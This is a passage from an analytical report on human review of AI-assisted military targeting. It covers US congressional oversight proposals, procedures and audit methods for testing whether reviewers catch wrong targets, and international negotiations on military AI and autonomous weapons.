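In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". Clark said ordinary planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supported oversight, but said the difficulty would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

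Section 1524 leaves the Pentagon to write the rules. They could require reviewers to open the original evidence for every target, or require a general level of human involvement and leave "appropriate" as vague as before.

As of early December 2026, none of this was law. Both houses still had to pass the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the president had to sign it. Negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions from the committee versions, so the June and July texts show what Congress was considering but may differ from what it enacts.

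### What an outsider can check

Laws already in force require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 or waives the directive's review, and to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act also gives Congress some insight into the department's legal analysis.

These duties concern autonomous weapons, and they produce information about policies and weapons, not about individual strikes. A senator could learn from them that the deputy secretary had waived a review for a new drone, but not whether anyone had opened the file on the Minab school. Most of the information goes to Congress, so a journalist or a victim's family may not even learn about the waiver.

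Directive 3000.09 lists the training and testing the Pentagon requires for its weapons, but outsiders can't use it to find out who reviewed the target of a particular strike that began with a Maven recommendation, how long the review took, or what evidence the reviewer had. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family, for example, could not use it to learn whether an algorithm had flagged the car beside him.

The Senate's record-keeping rule would improve this if it became law, because investigators could see which data led the system to propose a target. To judge the human review, they would also need to know which images the reviewer opened and how long he spent on them, and a log of the machine's data and logic might not include either. The House provision on auditability could cover the reviewer's actions if the Pentagon chose to write it that way. Neither provision appears to require the Pentagon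 to publish how often its reviewers reject a recommendation.

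## Proposals for making human review effective and checkable

Requiring a record of every review, as Congress could do, might not make the reviews any better. Officers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed ways to help reviewers catch wrong targets. An auditor would also need a way to check whether reviewers catch them.

Faas and colleagues cite a theory by Sterz and others that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions are useful for judging proposals. For example, a rule that adds a second signature gives another officer the means to stop a strike, but no new information about the target.

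### Agreeing which judgments stay human

Summers argues that Western militaries can't target at machine speed and also keep their present standard of human oversight. He wants them to redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. He writes that allied governments should agree now on which judgments to leave to humans, before they have fully integrated the software, because regulating a judgment that has become one step in a software process is much harder than banning a weapon.

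An agreement on human review might let software check a target against the no-strike list, but require a person to decide whether a building is in military use, whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and whether a lawful strike is wise. This would add little delay for planned targets, since staff have days to make these judgments. For guns that move within minutes, commanders would have to make some of these judgments in advance for a whole class of targets.

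The agreement would address one failure that Israeli officers described in Gaza, the fixed allowance of civilian deaths. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab, where a person seems to have made the final decision.

Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted rules and safeguards. This would have ruled out Lavender's list. It would also slow targeting more than the other proposals, and staff who went back to separate spreadsheets would again make errors from working on old copies.

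One safeguard proposed as a condition for ending a moratorium is easier to adopt on its own. Militaries would have to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can review 120 targets an hour, so the commander would approve no more than 120 an hour. Faster software would save preparation time, but the commander could strike more targets per hour only by adding reviewers.

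### Procedures for a 90-second decision

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, starts from a case in which the reviewer cannot be given more time. At 2.47 a.m. an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's software, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom he has met, have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. He has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. Neither has a written procedure, and the commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

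The article offers five draft procedures for units to adapt. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Procedure | What happens | Likely cost in time | Failure it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and any warning about the data; the commander acknowledges each | 10 to 20 seconds | A warning that nobody noticed |
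| Bias flag | Staff mark targets that rest on unknown or partner-supplied data, or on a recently updated model | Almost none, as the flag doesn't stop the strike | A run of errors from one source, found afterwards |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve riskier strikes | Minutes, up to a set maximum | One reviewer's oversight |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five set questions | At least 30 seconds | A target that nobody verified without the AI |
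| After-action review | The unit records the model, the score and the checks it made | None before the strike | Mistakes that recur across units |

The script contains the best idea and also shows how little can happen in 90 seconds. Its first question is whether the target is lawful on verification "independent of the AI". Five questions in 30 seconds allow six seconds each, which is enough to report that somebody has verified the target but not enough to verify it. Verification therefore has to happen during the 16 hours of preparation, and the script could force the ally's analysts to do it because they would know the question was coming. The last question is what the legal officer would want to know with ten more seconds. A commander who hears "whether the family is still inside" has learned something he could not have learned from a confidence score.

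Hearing "point nine four" read aloud during the call and response may reassure a commander too much if nobody has tested how often the model is right at that score.

The Cove also proposes a new legal review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. The addition of Grok to Maven during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the kind of change that would trigger one. Assaad and Dorsey would also require a review when a system's use changes. A review of Maven as a tool for analysing video, for example, might not cover its later use in targeting. Reviewing each update would take days or weeks but would not add to the time needed for each target. The reviews could catch a new version that fails in unfamiliar ways, but they could also delay repairs like those Palantir made to Maven after Minab.

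### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

An easier measure is to show the reviewer the date of the newest image, the original source of each report and the name of the person who last checked the label before showing the recommendation. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to design for this kind of auditing from the start, and consider models ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can question their reasoning. These details take seconds to read, and at Minab they could have revealed how old the intelligence was. But reviewers will probably stop noticing old dates if most files carry them.

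Having analysts judge each target before they see the machine's judgment would take longer. An analyst would judge the building from an unlabelled photograph, and if the result didn't match the database entry, a second analyst would review the file. At two minutes each, 1,000 fixed targets would take about 33 hours, or one hour and 40 minutes for each of 20 analysts. If 50 files then needed another half-hour each, that would add 25 hours, or an hour and a quarter per analyst. A headquarters could do all of this the day before an attack.

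This procedure suits errors visible from above, such as a sports field in a supposed naval base. It wouldn't detect a clinic in the basement of a plain building. For a person on Lavender's list, an analyst could similarly listen to recent calls and note who seems to be using the phone before seeing the name the software had attached to it.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. He compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team whose service fails more often than agreed must fix the cause before releasing new versions. He notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC),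 which promotes the law of war, has also recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety or legality.

The rule could prevent a second disaster with the same cause, though not the first. Reporters learned on 11 March that outdated data had probably led to the Minab strike, and US forces struck thousands more targets in Iran in the following weeks. A pause could have given analysts time to look for other buildings with old labels.

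How much a pause would disrupt operations depends on which missions count as comparable. Suspending Maven everywhere would also have slowed strikes on missile launchers, which did not share the school's problem. Suspending only its recommendations of fixed sites with old intelligence would have been much less disruptive. Because the enemy has a reason to invent evidence, someone would have to decide whether it is credible, and that person would have to be outside the command, which has a reason to doubt it. The duty to explain should apply even when a commander gets permission to keep using the system, since publishing an explanation doesn't slow any strike.

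### What an auditor could measure

An auditor needs to measure the reviews to judge whether such reforms work. CIGI wants governments to be clearer about how they test and monitor these systems, and a government could start by publishing four figures.

Review time per target is the easiest measure to collect, but an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A log of sources opened is better, but staff who know about it may click on everything, so an auditor should interview a sample of them about what they saw. The rejection rate is useful mainly alongside the reasons for rejection. The most important measure is the share of errors that reviewers catch, which no military appears to publish.

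The rejection rate can't replace it. Suppose two commands each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 990 of them.

| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | 99 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

Suppose Command A has good software and excellent reviewers, while Command B has poor software and reviewers who do no better than rejecting ten targets at random. A spokesperson for either could truthfully say that humans had rejected ten of the machine's targets.

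### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An auditor could tell the two commands apart by planting targets already known to be wrong. If testers mix 50 of them with 950 sound ones and the reviewers reject ten of the 50, the detection rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 per cent (Wilson method). With 500 planted errors and 100 caught, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 24 per cent. Both intervals assume that each catch is independent of the others, so the real uncertainty is wider if, for example, one tired officer handled 30 of the 50 wrong files.

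Testers must also count how many error-free files reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 20 per cent of the flawed files and 190 of the 950 error-free ones, which is also 20 per cent, they have shown no ability to tell the two apart. If they reject only five error-free files, they have some ability, even though they miss most errors.

The test result helps to estimate how many wrong targets reviewers miss in a real campaign. Suppose these reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations and correctly reject ten. If they catch a fifth of errors, the batch probably contained about 50 wrong targets, and 40 got through. Allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate alone, that number could be anywhere from about 20 to 80. If the test had shown a detection rate of 95 per cent, the same ten rejections would suggest that reviewers missed perhaps one wrong target or none.

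A test like this is dangerous without safeguards, because Maven can pass an approved target directly to an artillery unit's software. Testers should run it in an exercise or on a copy of the system with no link to any weapon. They should keep a separate list of the planted files and delete every file afterwards, because in the Minab case a wrong label stayed in the official database for years.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones, such as an outdated label, a phone now used by the target's brother, or three reports that repeat one informant. They should also be rare, because reviewers who see a wrong target in every 20 files may become unusually alert. But rarer errors require more reviewing time. Planting 50 errors at a rate of one in 100 takes 5,000 files. At ten minutes per file, 20 reviewers would each spend about 42 hours on them, or roughly a working week.

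Reviewers should not know which files the testers planted, and the testers should come from outside the command and report to someone outside it. Commanders should not use the scores to punish individuals, because an officer who fears losing his job may warn colleagues about the planted files, or reject every doubtful target during the test and go back to approving them afterwards.

### When slower review costs lives

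Officers who expect to fight a well-armed enemy have a serious objection to most of these proposals, which is that they add delay. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that more sensors, autonomous systems and networked operations will speed up the kill chain and leave commanders with less control over timing. Human delays would then tend to severely degrade the whole system's performance. A launcher that escapes during a second check may fire on soldiers or a city.

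Suppose a three-minute check on 100 suspected launchers lets ten of them escape, and each later kills two people, for a total of 20 deaths. If one of the 100 is actually a bus carrying 30 people, the check saves more lives than are lost through the delay, but only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Nobody can weigh these outcomes without knowing how often reviewers catch such errors, so militaries that worry about delay have as much reason as their critics to test reviewers.

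Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* supports part of the objection. It argues that putting a human in front of a machine doesn't automatically reduce risk and can create a false sense of security. That is a good reason to drop checks that catch nothing, but it doesn't justify skipping a look at a recent photograph.

The objection also applies to only some targets. Most of the US targets in Iran were not dynamic, and many of those were presumably fixed sites that would still have been there after another hour of checking. A military could keep short reviews for targets that are about to move or fire, and require the slower procedures for everything else. The Cove suggests something similar, a published matrix that would set a standard for each phase of targeting, each tempo and each role the AI plays.

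### How far states have gone

Several policies and international processes outside the United States address human judgment, but those that cover decision support contain little guidance on how to review a recommendation.

| Policy or process | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| British Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Yes, as part of AI in defence | "Appropriate human oversight" |
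| NATO's principles for AI in defence (2021, revised 2024) | Yes, as part of AI in defence | Appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility |
| Australian defence AI policy (March 2026) | Yes, as part of AI in defence | Lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No, only autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control, in a text that isn't binding |
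| UN exchanges on military AI (June 2026) | Yes | Nothing yet |

An officer who spends an hour on a target could satisfy the British, NATO and Australian wording, and perhaps so could one who spends 20 seconds. The Australian policy commits the country to legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. But The Cove reports that the policy is not yet a standard a commander can train to, and that Australians working with allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. This supports Summers's case for an agreement among allies, because otherwise the country that supplies the software sets the standard for everyone who uses it.

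The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. Its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only weapons that can work without a human operator intervening. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without that intervention the core of the definition. The draft therefore does not cover decision-support software.

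The group also discussed excluding weapons aimed at a specific group of targets that people had chosen. In September its chair explained that this meant targets that personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. One delegate argued that a human has already made the critical judgment when personnel have determined the target (United Nations transcript). On that view, an officer who approves a machine's list of 100 buildings with one tap might count as having determined all 100.

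Some measures in the 2025 draft would suit decision support well. Under the draft, states would limit the number of engagements, provide understandable interfaces, and prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can change status, as when a civilian bus carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. Allowing quick approval only for recommendations of objects that are military by nature would have slowed attacks on family houses in Gaza. It would have helped less at Minab, where the database labelled the school as part of a naval base.

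The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions required consensus, and Al-Monitor (2026) had reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia reportedly still refused the word "negotiate" in the early hours of 21 November, and by 3.30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead.

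The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Even the treaty the majority wanted would not have covered Maven and Lavender unless states had also widened the definition.

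The UN General Assembly has a separate process that does cover them. According to the United Nations, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 in December 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States, Israel and Russia among the five against. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at the three-day meeting in June, which the United States did not attend, warned that faster targeting leaves less time for informed human judgment. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed only that further talks would be useful.

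UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to send a factual summary of the meeting to the Assembly's disarmament committee. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, though the great powers' reluctance to make rules together will make that difficult.
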